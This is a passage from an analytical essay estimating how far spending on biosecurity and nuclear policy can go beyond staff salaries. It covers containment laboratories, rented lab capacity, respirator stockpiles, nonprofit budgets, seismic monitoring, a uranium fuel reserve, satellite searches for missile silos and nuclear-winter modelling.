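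NEIDL has the same pattern on a smaller scale. A substantial portion of its staff work on infrastructure, safety and operations, and it had 20 inspections in one year, according to Boston University's *BU's Leading Home for Infectious Diseases Research to Get Major Upgrade*. The NIH gave it $11.0 million for operations in the 2009 financial year, according to the grant database Grantome, three years before its first laboratories opened. AI Analytics' *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories Operations* lists a yearly grant of $11.5 million by 2021. That is only 5% more, although prices had risen by about a quarter.

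The grant's recorded project period ends in 2026, and its renewal is uncertain. Staff members told *Nature* that the NIH institute for infectious diseases will probably give biodefence and pandemic preparedness a lower priority (Van Beusekom, 2026, *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*). A private donor could pay for a modest new laboratory but would then depend on the government to keep it running.

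### Whether more laboratories make people safer

Opponents of new high-containment laboratories argue that each one adds a place from which a pathogen could escape. In Boston, the community organiser Penn Loh told The Scientist that the laboratory's neighbourhood was more densely populated than that of any comparable American level 4 site. In Kansas, the danger is mainly to farming. GAO warned that an American outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which NBAF will study, could cost billions of dollars, and Kansas is one of the country's main cattle states. For many years, federal law allowed the live virus only on Plum Island.

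The risk of an escape grows with the number of laboratories. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a dangerous pathogen out. Ten laboratories running for 30 years would have a 26% chance of at least one escape, and 20 would have a 45% chance. Many escapes would infect nobody, but a single escape of a virus that spreads easily could do more harm than decades of research had prevented. More laboratories also mean more people with the skills and access to misuse a pathogen, although the FBI checks staff before they may work with the most dangerous ones.

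Supporters reply that these laboratories work under close supervision. Boston University says that NEIDL answers to more than a dozen government agencies and other bodies, that inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, and that staff must check the containment systems every day before work begins. These rules make accidents less likely, but even a new building can fail to meet them, as NBAF did. The approval process worked as intended there, since the USDA could not bring in the most dangerous animal pathogens until it had fixed the faults.

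Supporters also argue that outbreaks will happen with or without laboratories. After the Bundibugyo form of Ebola began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026, NEIDL and a level 4 laboratory in Texas began work on vaccines and treatments. According to Galveston National Laboratory's *GNL In the News* (2026), the Texas team could return to a vaccine candidate it had developed during an earlier outbreak. It could start quickly because it already had the building, staff and earlier results.

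This is a good argument for keeping some laboratories open and staffed, but a weaker one for building another. The extra benefit of a new laboratory depends on whether the existing ones are full, but it would add risk either way. Where trained people are the limit, a new building would mostly spread the same people across more sites. Paying to staff and maintain an existing laboratory would add research without adding a site, although the extra work would still carry some risk.

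### Renting laboratory capacity

A group can avoid building its own laboratory by paying a contract laboratory, a company or university that runs experiments for others. Active Site did this for part of its trial, sending samples to a company called Plasmidsaurus for one kind of DNA sequencing instead of buying its own machines. It got the results within 24 hours.

Contract laboratories usually quote a price for each study, so there is no standard price like the hourly price of a chip. For high containment, NEIDL and NBAF allow a rough estimate. Almost half of NEIDL's space is for containment laboratories, so its 2021 operating grant comes to about $115,000 a year per 1,000 square feet of containment space, excluding the scientists and whatever the university pays. At NBAF, where just over half of the space is for levels 3 and 4, the expected running cost is about $645,000 a year per 1,000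 square feet, including the scientists. Recovering the construction cost over 30 years would add about $130,000 a year. A group that rents a 1,000-square-foot suite for a year might therefore pay several hundred thousand dollars, plus the owner's profit.

A rented laboratory still needs trained people. Anyone who holds the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, so an unregistered customer must leave the handling to the laboratory's staff. If those staff are already busy, a new customer either waits or displaces someone else. The laboratory cannot quickly add space either. GAO earlier found delays of a year or more in approving major changes such as new laboratory rooms.

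Remotely operated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments on instructions that researchers send over the internet, could go further for low-risk work. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British government research funding agency, describes systems in which AI also chooses the next experiment, but says they are at an early stage. If they become reliable, each researcher could use far more laboratory capacity, much as AI agents let a researcher use more compute. The laboratory's operator would need to check what customers order, because it might never meet them.

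Sharing equipment saves the most money. Suppose a robotic workstation costs $1 million, lasts five years and needs $300,000 a year for staff and upkeep, for a total of $500,000 a year. If many customers keep it busy around the clock, each hour costs about $57. A biosecurity group that needs 200 hours a year could rent them for about $11,000 plus the operator's margin, or pay $500,000 a year for its own machine, which would sit idle 98% of the time.

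## Respirators for a whole population

Stockpiling respirators is the clearest case of spending that needs almost no researchers, because, unlike with a rented laboratory, someone only has to order the masks, store them and replace them when they expire. The list of spending ideas with the estimate of roughly $100 million a year for AI safety compute also includes buying masks for everyone in the United States, in case an AI system designs a biological weapon. The list's figure is $3 billion, rounded from $3.15 billion for three masks at $3 each for 350 million people.

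The idea comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grantmaking, but he wants governments and donors to buy reusable respirators, not three $3 masks. Reusable respirators cost much more but can last through a pandemic. According to his essay *The Four Pillars* (2025), a disposable N95 mask, which filters out at least 95% of particles, costs $0.50 to $1 and lasts about two days. Three of them would protect someone for less than a week.

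### Why the lungs come first

Snyder-Beattie concedes that attackers have a large cost advantage. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the September 2001 attacks, while a researcher had made a related virus for about $100,000. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that has no vaccine.

But every pathogen has to enter the body, and a filter stops particles whatever they carry. The lungs are the hardest route to protect, because people cannot stop breathing and, by his figure, the lungs have 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. People can sterilise water and improvise goggles, but improvising a good mask is much harder.

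Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, which have a soft facepiece, usually silicone, and replaceable filters. A good one lets through about 1% of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, two people who both wear one reduce the particles passing between them by a factor of 10,000. He thinks this might stop any virus that spreads from person to person, even measles, because one person can breathe out only so many particles.

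He calls his strategy "basically a plan to buy time". Workers who run power plants, water systems and hospitals would wear respirators while other people stayed at home and scientists developed treatments. The strategy also includes protected buildings, early detection and faster development of medicines.

The plan assumes that people would wear the respirators properly, which Snyder-Beattie expects if infection means almost certain death. He thinks Covid-19 killed many people but was not deadly enough to make everyone do whatever it took. A stockpile might therefore help less in milder pandemics, which are more likely.

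The plan also assumes that people have somewhere safe to take the respirator off to eat and sleep. That might not hold for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They might persist in soil and dust, in which case only the wearer's respirator would filter them, with no second mask at the source. The reduction would then be 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough.

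### The sum with reusable respirators

*Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, puts the price of an elastomeric respirator at $20 to $40. Snyder-Beattie gives a range of $20 to $80 but is reasonably confident that manufacturers could bring the price down to $10 by using food-grade silicone, simplifying the design and making far more respirators. Some overseas manufacturers already claim prices below $5. The table gives the cost of one respirator per person.

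| Price | 30 million workers | 50 million workers | 350 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 million | $500 million | $3.5 billion |
| $30 | $900 million | $1.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| $50 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $17.5 billion |

The number of essential workers is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists uses about 50 million, while Snyder-Beattie cites studies that suggest protecting 12 to 45 million people would keep infrastructure running. His goal for the United States is 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That allows at most $17 each, including delivery, which is less than the lowest price in the Federation's range.

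At $30 each, the original $3.15 billion would buy respirators for 105 million people, twice the number of essential workers but less than a third of the population. Covering everyone beyond the first 50 million would cost another $9 billion. Those people could mostly stay at home in the worst pandemics, so their respirators would probably do much less good per dollar. Many would also be for children, who would need smaller sizes.

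The annual cost depends on shelf life as well as price. According to the Federation, facepieces often keep for ten years and filters typically for five. If a new set of filters costs $10, each respirator costs $40 over ten years, or $4 a year. That is $200 million a year for 50 million workers and $1.4 billion for the whole population. Snyder-Beattie's more hopeful figures, $10 and a shelf life of 20 years, give $175 million a year for everyone. He says this would be two orders of magnitude cheaper than American missile defence, which costs about $10 billion a year. It would be 57 times cheaper on his figures and seven times cheaper at current prices and shelf lives.

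Storage adds little to the cost. An elastomeric respirator takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug. If each needs a litre of space with its packaging, 350 million would fill about 1.5 million square feet of warehouse, stacked 2.5 metres high. At an assumed annual rent of $10 per square foot, that space would cost $15 million a year. The Federation estimates that an equivalent supply of disposable masks would need more than 60 times the space. At the prices in *The Four Pillars*, six months of disposable masks would also cost $45 to $90 per person, and the masks typically expire after five years.

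Some workers cannot wear a tight-fitting respirator, for example because of a beard or a medical device. They could use powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer, but these cost $600 to $2,500 each. Buying them for just 1% of 50 million workers would cost $300 million to $1.25 billion. The upper figure is nearly as much as elastomeric respirators would cost for all the other workers.

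### What still needs testing

A respirator protects its wearer only if it seals against the face. *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks* (2020) reports that nearly half of health workers who pass a fit test fail a repeat test three months later. Elastomeric respirators seal better than disposables, and Snyder-Beattie says the model he showed his interviewer fits 90% of faces at the first attempt. Respirators delivered to people's homes would need a high first-attempt rate, because nobody would be there to check the fit.

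The US government has already tried handing out these respirators during a pandemic. Edirisooriya and Haas (2023), in *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, surveyed 882 health workers and emergency responders whose employers had received them from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. When they answered, 34% had not had a fit test and 37% had received no training, although their employers had to follow federal rules on respirators. Trained workers rated their confidence that the respirator protected them from Covid-19 at 80 out of 100, against 64 for the untrained. The survey did not measure actual protection, and people who dislike respirators may have been less likely to answer.

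Evidence on whether people would wear these respirators is mixed. Edirisooriya and Haas list earlier findings of skin irritation, moisture, breathing resistance and difficulty talking. Snyder-Beattie says health workers dislike them, but the Federation cites studies in which workers preferred them to disposables in risky settings. Both could be true if people put up with discomfort when they feel in danger. Researchers could learn more by asking several hundred workers to wear them for whole shifts over several weeks.

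Shelf life needs testing too. Snyder-Beattie's 20-year figure is based on current tests, and he would like more of them. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which certifies American respirators, has studied how storage affects disposable ones. AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021) reports that NIOSH collected about 4,000 from ten stockpile sites and found substantial differences between some stored products and the same models on the open market. If elastomeric facepieces last 20 years instead of ten, the buyer of 50 million avoids spending $1.5 billion to replace them after the first decade.

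Manufacturers would also need to show how quickly they could make tens of millions of respirators and filters, and whether cheaper materials work as well. Ten researchers working on all these questions for three years at $250,000 a year each, with another $5 million a year for testing, would cost $22.5 million. That is 1.5% of the cost of $30 respirators for 50 million workers, and 0.2% of the cost for the whole population.

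Past research grants were smaller still. Longterm Wiki's *Convergent Research — Biosecurity Projects* records a single $400,000 grant in 2023 that covered protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light and disease surveillance. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic* says that respiratory masks have seen little innovation since the mid-1990s.

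### What governments and donors have paid for

American purchases of reusable respirators have been tiny compared with the sums in the table. In July 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services awarded $3.6 million for elastomeric respirators and filters, according to SAM Daily's *Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators* (2021). That November, MSA Safety received another $4 million contract to supply the national stockpile, according to its *MSA Awarded Federal Contract to Make Elastomeric Respirators in North Carolina* (2021). At $20 to $40 per respirator, the two contracts would buy at most 380,000, enough for less than 1% of essential workers. Dentec Safety, another manufacturer, also won a contract that year.

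The government has spent much more on disposables. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, lists two awards totalling $200 million to expand production by 26 million masks a month. It also paid O&M Halyard $29 million to produce 130 million masks and Moldex $20 million to produce 38 million. By 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable respirators, enough to give 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days. Snyder-Beattie first told his interviewer that the stockpile's problem during Covid-19 was expired masks, but later corrected this to say that it had too few.

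Buyers also lose interest after an emergency. The Federation reports that many states have begun disposing of supplies bought in 2020. Emory University's *Emory’s surplus PPE distribution supports global, local and sustainable stewardship* (2026) describes how the university gave away pallets of unused pandemic equipment as it neared expiry.

Private donors have mostly paid for preparation. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for biosecurity projects that closed on 11 May, says the funder expected to give more than $100 million for biosecurity that year. Its four categories cover clean air and protective equipment, technical safeguards, policy, and attracting people to the field. Coefficient Giving says it is much less likely to fund some other areas, including sequencing to detect pathogens, the subject of SecureBio's work.

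The call's examples of respirator projects include a cheap device that measures particles inside a mask, advocacy for government stockpiles, and persuading philanthropists to pay for respirators for a whole country's key workers. The funder has already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways to clean air. The call does not include how much either received. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes further funding for persuading officials.

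Even if Coefficient Giving spent the entire $100 million on respirators, it could buy only 3.3 million at $30 each, or 10 million at $10. Snyder-Beattie has suggested that a group of philanthropists could buy 30 million for $150 million to $300 million. They would need a nonprofit to manage manufacturing and delivery, and he was looking for a senior person to lead one. So even this purchase needs a few skilled people, though in manufacturing and logistics rather than science.

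### Buying protection and buying research

In the earlier formula, respirators belong to S, the spending that needs almost no researchers. Maintaining them for 50 million workers would cost $200 million a year. This would raise what the hypothetical field of 200 researchers can absorb from $60 million a year to $260 million, and its capital share from a third to 85%, but the researchers would do the same experiments as before.

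The case for including the purchase is that donors want fewer people to die, and research is only one way to achieve that. Respirators also make some research more useful. An early warning from wastewater sequencing helps more if workers have protection while laboratories develop a vaccine, and laboratory staff would need respirators too. A funder with $1 billion for biosecurity and few good researchers to hire would reasonably want to know that it could buy equipment instead.

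The main objection is that including S hides the shortage of researchers. A donor told that biosecurity can absorb $260 million a year might expect four times as many discoveries as $60 million would produce. If respirators count, so do vaccines, hospital beds and air filters, and a field's total then depends mostly on how much protective equipment someone chooses to include.

Estimates of how much money biosecurity can absorb should include respirators, but estimates of how far its research can grow should leave them out unless they are bought for research. For example, if researchers gave 100,000 workers respirators from a national stockpile of 50 million and tested the fit every year, the $3 million spent on those respirators, at $30 each, would be research capital. The other 49.9 million would be for protection.

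Governments are the usual buyers of that protection, and a simple estimate suggests why. The Federation puts the chance of a future pandemic at 4% to 11% or more over 20 years, which is about 2% to 5.5% over ten. Suppose that respirators would save 1% of 50 million workers, or 500,000 lives, in such a pandemic. A ten-year supply costing $2 billion would then save 10,000 to 27,500 lives on average, at $73,000 to $200,000 each. That is worth buying for a government willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, but not for a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000, unless the donor gives great weight to preventing human extinction. Snyder-Beattie does, and puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%.

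Governments can also spread the cost. The Federation wants the US government to require organisations that receive emergency preparedness money to keep one reusable respirator for each critical worker. A donor who bought the respirators first might weaken the case for such a rule, and would have to buy them again when they expired.

A cheaper option for donors is to persuade the government to buy respirators. If a $5 million campaign raises the chance of a $1.5 billion federal purchase by more than a third of a percentage point, it puts more of them into storage, on average, than spending the same money on them directly. The donor would still rely on later administrations to replace the stock.

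## Nuclear policy: mostly salaries, with a few purchases of equipment

Nuclear policy groups have no equivalent of the respirator, which a small office could order by the million. The Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit that advocates limits on nuclear weapons, had office equipment with a book value of $4,040 in June 2024, according to Siviq, which republishes American nonprofits' tax returns.

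### Three nuclear budgets and two AI safety budgets

The Arms Control Association spent $1.82 million in the year to June 2024, 63% of it on its 13 employees. Travel took 1%, and depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its equipment, took 0.1%. Siviq's copy does not itemize about a fifth of the spending. Much of that is probably rent, because the association had nearly $1 million in future lease payments. It may also include staff benefits, in which case the staff share is above 63%.

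The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another small Washington group, spent $1.49 million in 2024, 66% of it on staff, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Excluding the $175,000 it gave away in grants, the staff share was 75%. All other expenses, including rent, travel, meetings and equipment, made up 22% of total spending, so its capital share must be lower than that.

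The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, is much larger and also works on biosecurity. *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, an entry in the news organisation ProPublica's database of tax returns, puts its 2024 spending at $26.1 million. Wages, excluding benefits, were 36% of that, down from 47% of the $19.0 million it spent in 2023. They account for only 5% of the $7.1 million increase. NTI can evidently spend more without hiring, but the extra money could as easily have gone to consultants, events and partner groups as to equipment.

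Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that studies hacking and deception by AI systems, is about the same size as the two small nuclear groups. It spent $1.51 million in 2024. Siviq lists 22% for employees and 36% for contract research, 58% in total. Information technology, which probably includes compute, took 11%, and travel and meetings, including a conference for 200 people, took 14%. METR's wages came to 50% of its $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR's accounts understate its use of compute because AI companies give it free tokens.

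| Organisation | Field | Spending | Share spent on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, year to June 2024 | Nuclear | $1.82 million | 63% |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024 | Nuclear | $1.49 million | 66%, or 75% leaving out grants |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2024 | Nuclear and biosecurity | $26.1 million | 36% before benefits |
| Palisade Research, 2024 | AI safety | $1.51 million | 22%, or 58% with contract researchers |
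| METR, 2024 | AI safety | $8.2 million | 50% before benefits |

Nuclear and AI safety groups spend overlapping shares of their budgets on staff, so those shares alone don't show that nuclear work is more labour-intensive. The groups differ in what they buy with the rest. The Arms Control Association's office expenses and depreciation come to 1.3% of its spending, or about $1,800 per employee. Palisade's office expenses and information technology come to 13%, or about $9,000 for each of its 21 employees and overseas workers. Both shares are far below the 83% of SecureBio's sequencing grant that flow cells would take at list price.

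A single year's accounts can also mislead. ProPublica's *Arms Control Association* shows that wages made up 80% of the association's spending in the year to June 2021 and 39% in the year to June 2025. In the latest year the wage bill fell by $492,000 while total spending fell by $127,000. People may have left, or the association may have recorded some staff costs under another heading. An ordinary nuclear policy group probably spends two thirds to three quarters of its budget on staff, and most of the rest on rent, services and travel.

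### Why the work needs experienced people

An analyst can learn the published facts about an arsenal in a few months. Finding out which official could change a launch procedure takes much longer, and becoming someone that official will agree to meet takes longer still.

NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons that NTI ran with the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center. Its members included two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Stephen Hadley, and a former acting director of the CIA. They spent nearly a year on a US strategy, and the three organisations then briefed senators and officials in Washington, Paris and London, and at the European Union and NATO. Younger analysts could have written many of the same recommendations but would have had trouble getting those meetings.

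Unofficial diplomacy depends even more on who takes part. NTI promotes "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed government checks that nobody could launch its weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The US government carried out such a review between 2022 and 2024 after NTI pressed for one. In 2025 NTI held workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts, and its delegation to Beijing also met senior officials from the foreign ministry and the Communist Party.

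That November the Chinese government published an arms control document that included language on preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. NTI presents this as a result of its progress. The claim is plausible but hard to check, since China had its own reasons to include the passage. The passage also may not have changed how China handles its missiles.

Extra money quickly stops being useful in this kind of work. Suppose a former official can spare 30 days a year, and each workshop takes ten days, including preparation and travel. The official can attend three a year. If each workshop has a delegation of ten at $10,000 a person, the three cost $300,000. A donor who offers $3 million could fund thirty workshops, but holding them would require nine more officials as trusted as the first.

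Donors cannot buy security clearances either. In the United States, a government agency has to sponsor a clearance for someone whose job or contract requires access to classified information. Former officials often know which questions matter, even though they are not allowed to publish the classified information they saw. Analysts without that background rely on budgets, speeches, satellite images and interviews, and they need years of practice to tell a meaningful change from a routine one.

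When the number of specialists is fixed, extra money tends to raise their pay, give them assistants or produce more reports on the same subject. Campaigns can use more money. In Nevada, the only state with a site ready for explosive nuclear tests, NTI ran a public education campaign, commissioned a poll and built a coalition that included the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce and victims of earlier tests. The state legislature unanimously passed a resolution urging the federal government to keep its moratorium on testing. A group could run similar campaigns elsewhere by hiring pollsters and local organisers, who don't need to be nuclear experts. This spending gets around a shortage of specialists, but little of it is capital.

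The number of specialists may not be fixed, however. The Arms Control Association's revenue fell from $1.96 million in 2012 to $1.49 million in the year to June 2025, before allowing for inflation. All three nuclear groups spent more than they raised in their latest year. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, ended its programme in 2023. Some experienced people have probably left because nobody would pay them, and a donor could bring some of them back. If the field lacks money for salaries rather than talent, a grant for salaries would do more than a grant for equipment.

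### Seismic stations near the test sites

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to follow. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on testing, partly because it doubted anyone could verify one.

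Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American group, arranged the project with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy. Seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Colorado supplied the expertise. Within weeks of the signing, Americans were making seismic recordings at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, the first of three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. The plan also included three stations around the Nevada test site.

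An underground explosion sends out waves that seismometers can pick up thousands of kilometres away. For a test in the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, a common formula relates the magnitude m of the signal to the explosive yield Y in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of about 4.45. A test of 150 kilotons, the limit the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1974, has a magnitude of about 6.1. Each tenfold cut in yield lowers the magnitude by 0.75, so a network that can detect signals 0.75 magnitude units weaker can detect explosions a tenth as large. Nearby stations help because seismic waves fade with distance, especially the high-frequency waves that seismologists use to tell explosions from earthquakes. The worry in the 1980s was that a country might cheat by setting off a small test in a large cavity to muffle it.

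The Kazakh recordings showed that the ground was quiet and that high-frequency waves travelled through it well, both of which make small tests easier to detect. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. The scientists still gathered data from earthquakes and from chemical explosions they set off that September for calibration.

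The monitoring project was cheap for what it did. Assuming each of six stations cost $200,000 to build, ship and install, the equipment came to $1.2 million, which private donors paid. A few dozen scientists and technicians were enough to run it. Its main result was political: it showed that Soviet leaders would let foreigners operate monitoring equipment near a secret site. In 1988 the US and Soviet governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. They might have done so without the project, since relations were improving fast for other reasons.

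Cochran's group and the Academy did something similar in July 1989, when American scientists took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and measured the warhead on a cruise missile. Again the instrument was easy to obtain, but nobody could have bought a place on the ship.

### A reserve of reactor fuel

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which the share of the easily split isotope has been raised from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. A country that fears losing its fuel supply therefore has a legitimate reason to build an enrichment plant that could later help it make a bomb.

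In September 2006 NTI offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, $50 million towards a reserve of fuel that a country could buy from if its normal supply failed for political reasons. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett. NTI required the IAEA to approve the reserve and its member states to add $100 million in cash or uranium.

The United States gave about $50 million, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway provided most of the rest. Kazakhstan agreed to host the store, which opened at a metallurgical plant in the city of Oskemen in 2017. In late 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's pledge, the IAEA received the uranium, about 90 tonnes, enough to load one large reactor.

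The reserve is the clearest nuclear case of spending that needs almost no researchers. It required lawyers, diplomats and a contractor with a secure warehouse, but no extra research from the field's analysts. The IAEA expected the $150 million to cover the purchase and about 20 years of operation. Buffett's share comes to $2.5 million a year over that period, more than the Arms Control Association's annual budget. Each dollar he gave brought in two from governments.

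It is harder to say whether the reserve has made the world safer. No country is known to have drawn on it. It may still have succeeded, since it is meant to reassure countries that may never need it, but the ordinary market may already have given them enough security. Russia also keeps a reserve for the same purpose. Critics add that a government that wants a bomb, or wants its own enrichment plant for national pride, will not change its mind over one reactor's worth of fuel in Kazakhstan. A country that gave up plans to enrich uranium and named the reserve as a reason would be good evidence that it works, but no clear example has appeared.

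### Missile silos in satellite pictures

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, of the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos. An analyst at a US Air Force research institute then identified a third in Inner Mongolia.

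The analysts worked from commercial satellite images. Planet, an American company, photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day at a resolution of about three metres. That is too coarse to show much of a silo, but builders had put up large domes to hide the digging, and analysts had seen similar domes at an older Chinese training site. The domes stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. Once the analysts had found a field, they used sharper images to look for roads, trenches and cable routes.

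The silos in the Hami field are three kilometres apart, so each takes up about nine square kilometres and the whole field covers about 1,000. At an assumed $20 per square kilometre for sharp images, photographing the whole field once costs $20,000, or about a month of an analyst's time at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier. Working out where to look and what the domes meant cost more than the images.

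Money could widen the search, up to a point. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to check an image of 100 square kilometres, one pass over the whole country takes 800 hours, or five months of full-time work. Software that recognises domes or new roads could first discard nearly all of the images, so a group that paid for images, compute and an engineer could repeat the search every month with the same analysts. Of the jobs nuclear analysts do, this is probably the one where capital can most easily replace labour.

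The discoveries told the public about silos the US government already knew about. After the second one, US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, remarked that the public was finding out what the military had been saying for some time. Independent images still matter because other governments and legislators can check them without trusting American intelligence. They may matter more now that the United States and Russia have stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces, with the last inspections in March 2020. But an empty silo looks much like a full one from above, and the images did not show how many missiles China meant to put in the silos.

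### Climate and crop models

Coefficient Giving granted about $3 million in 2017 for research on how a nuclear war would affect the climate and food supplies. Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado led the work, which built on studies of "nuclear winter" from the 1980s.

The calculation has four stages. Researchers first estimate how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. A climate model then simulates how the soot spreads and how much it reduces sunlight, temperature and rainfall. Crop and fishery models use those changes to estimate how much food production would be lost. Finally, the researchers compare the remaining calories with what each country's population needs.

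In 2022 ten researchers led by Lili Xia of Rutgers published results in *Nature Food* for six possible nuclear wars that would produce between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger far from the fighting.

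Compute is essential to this research but makes up little of its cost. Six wars and a comparison without war, each run three times for 15 years, come to 315 simulated years. If each simulated year takes 2,000 hours on one processor core at four cents an hour, the total is about $25,000, or less than 1% of the grant. Twenty times as much computing would take about a sixth of the grant. University researchers can often use publicly funded supercomputers without paying, so the cost to a donor may be lower.

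The main disagreement is about how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and estimated much less than Robock and his colleagues, who replied that the team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. More runs of the climate model cannot settle this, because every run starts from the soot estimate. Better surveys of what would burn in real cities, and larger fire simulations checked against real fires, would help more. That work needs some equipment and compute, but it also needs people who understand fires, and nuclear policy groups employ very few of them.

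The grant was modest, and other funders and governments have followed up on its result. The US Congress asked the National Academies to study the question, and in 2025 the United Nations appointed a panel of 21 scientists to review the effects of nuclear war.

### What belongs to governments

The nuclear field has a great deal of capital, nearly all of it held by states. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network designed to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The network monitors rock, oceans and air for signs of explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It cost about $1 billion to build, and the organisation's annual budget is around $130 million, about 70 times the Arms Control Association's. Member states fund it, although the treaty has never taken effect. The organisation has detected every test that North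 Korea has announced, and NTI cites it for the finding that no other country has carried out an explosive test this century.

A private donor would add little by building a rival network. Stations have to be on some country's territory, and their findings count in a dispute because governments agreed to the system in advance. A donor can instead pay scientists to study the existing network's data, which the organisation shares with approved researchers.

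Private groups cannot use other kinds of capital at all, since they cannot buy spy satellites, inspect warheads or install locks at a foreign weapons store. The United States alone spends roughly $2.5 billion a year to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Even commercial images are subject to some government control, because American law lets officials restrict what licensed companies photograph.

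Private money has been most useful where governments had access but could not pay. In 2002 the United States, Russia and Serbia wanted to remove 48 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about two bombs, from an old research institute at Vinča, near Belgrade. Serbia also wanted help cleaning up the site's spent fuel, but the American government had no authority to fund the cleanup. NTI promised $5 million for it, and the uranium was soon sent to Russia. Opportunities like this are valuable but rare, and a donor usually hears of one only through people who know the officials involved.

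### Is the field labour-bound by nature?

One view is that nuclear policy needs little equipment because the work consists of understanding and influencing the few governments that control the weapons. Physical tests can be useful, but whether they happen depends on permission and trust. The seismic project needed Velikhov, the fuel reserve needed a vote at the IAEA, and the silo pictures needed analysts who already knew what a Chinese silo looked like. On this view, a donor who offered $50 million for equipment would receive mostly weak proposals.

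The opposite view is that the field has few equipment projects because funders have seldom asked for any. Private foundations spend only a few tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear risk, usually in grants that pay a small staff for a year or two. A director who has to raise next year's salaries doesn't draft a proposal for a $10 million monitoring system, and over time the field trains and hires people who write reports. GradientDissenter gives a similar explanation for why AI safety researchers outside the companies rarely ask for more compute. The past equipment projects support this view, because they achieved a lot for their cost.

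That support is weaker than it looks. People remember the seismic stations and the fuel reserve because they worked, or were at least set up, while failed equipment projects are mostly forgotten. The stations and the reserve also didn't lead to a larger stream of spending. The Natural Resources Defense Council did not go on to build dozens of networks, and the world needs only one fuel reserve. Donors can, however, pay for more satellite images and modelling every year.

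NTI has begun to look for more technical work. In its 2024 annual report, NTI (2025) announced FutureSafe, a programme on AI and emerging technology whose aims include encouraging AI tools for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons and verifying agreements. Dimitri Kusnezov, who previously ran the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security, leads it. NTI's biosecurity staff have already started a pilot that uses AI to search public information for signs of illicit weapons work. A nuclear version could combine satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and would use far more data and compute than a nuclear think tank normally buys. Experts would still need to judge what the software flagged, as they do at SecureBio.

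Even generous equipment budgets would be small at first. If the Arms Control Association gave each of its 13 employees $20,000 a year for images, data and compute, it would spend $260,000, and its capital share would rise from about 1% to 14%, close to Palisade's. Many of its staff edit, lobby or run the office and would have little use for the money.

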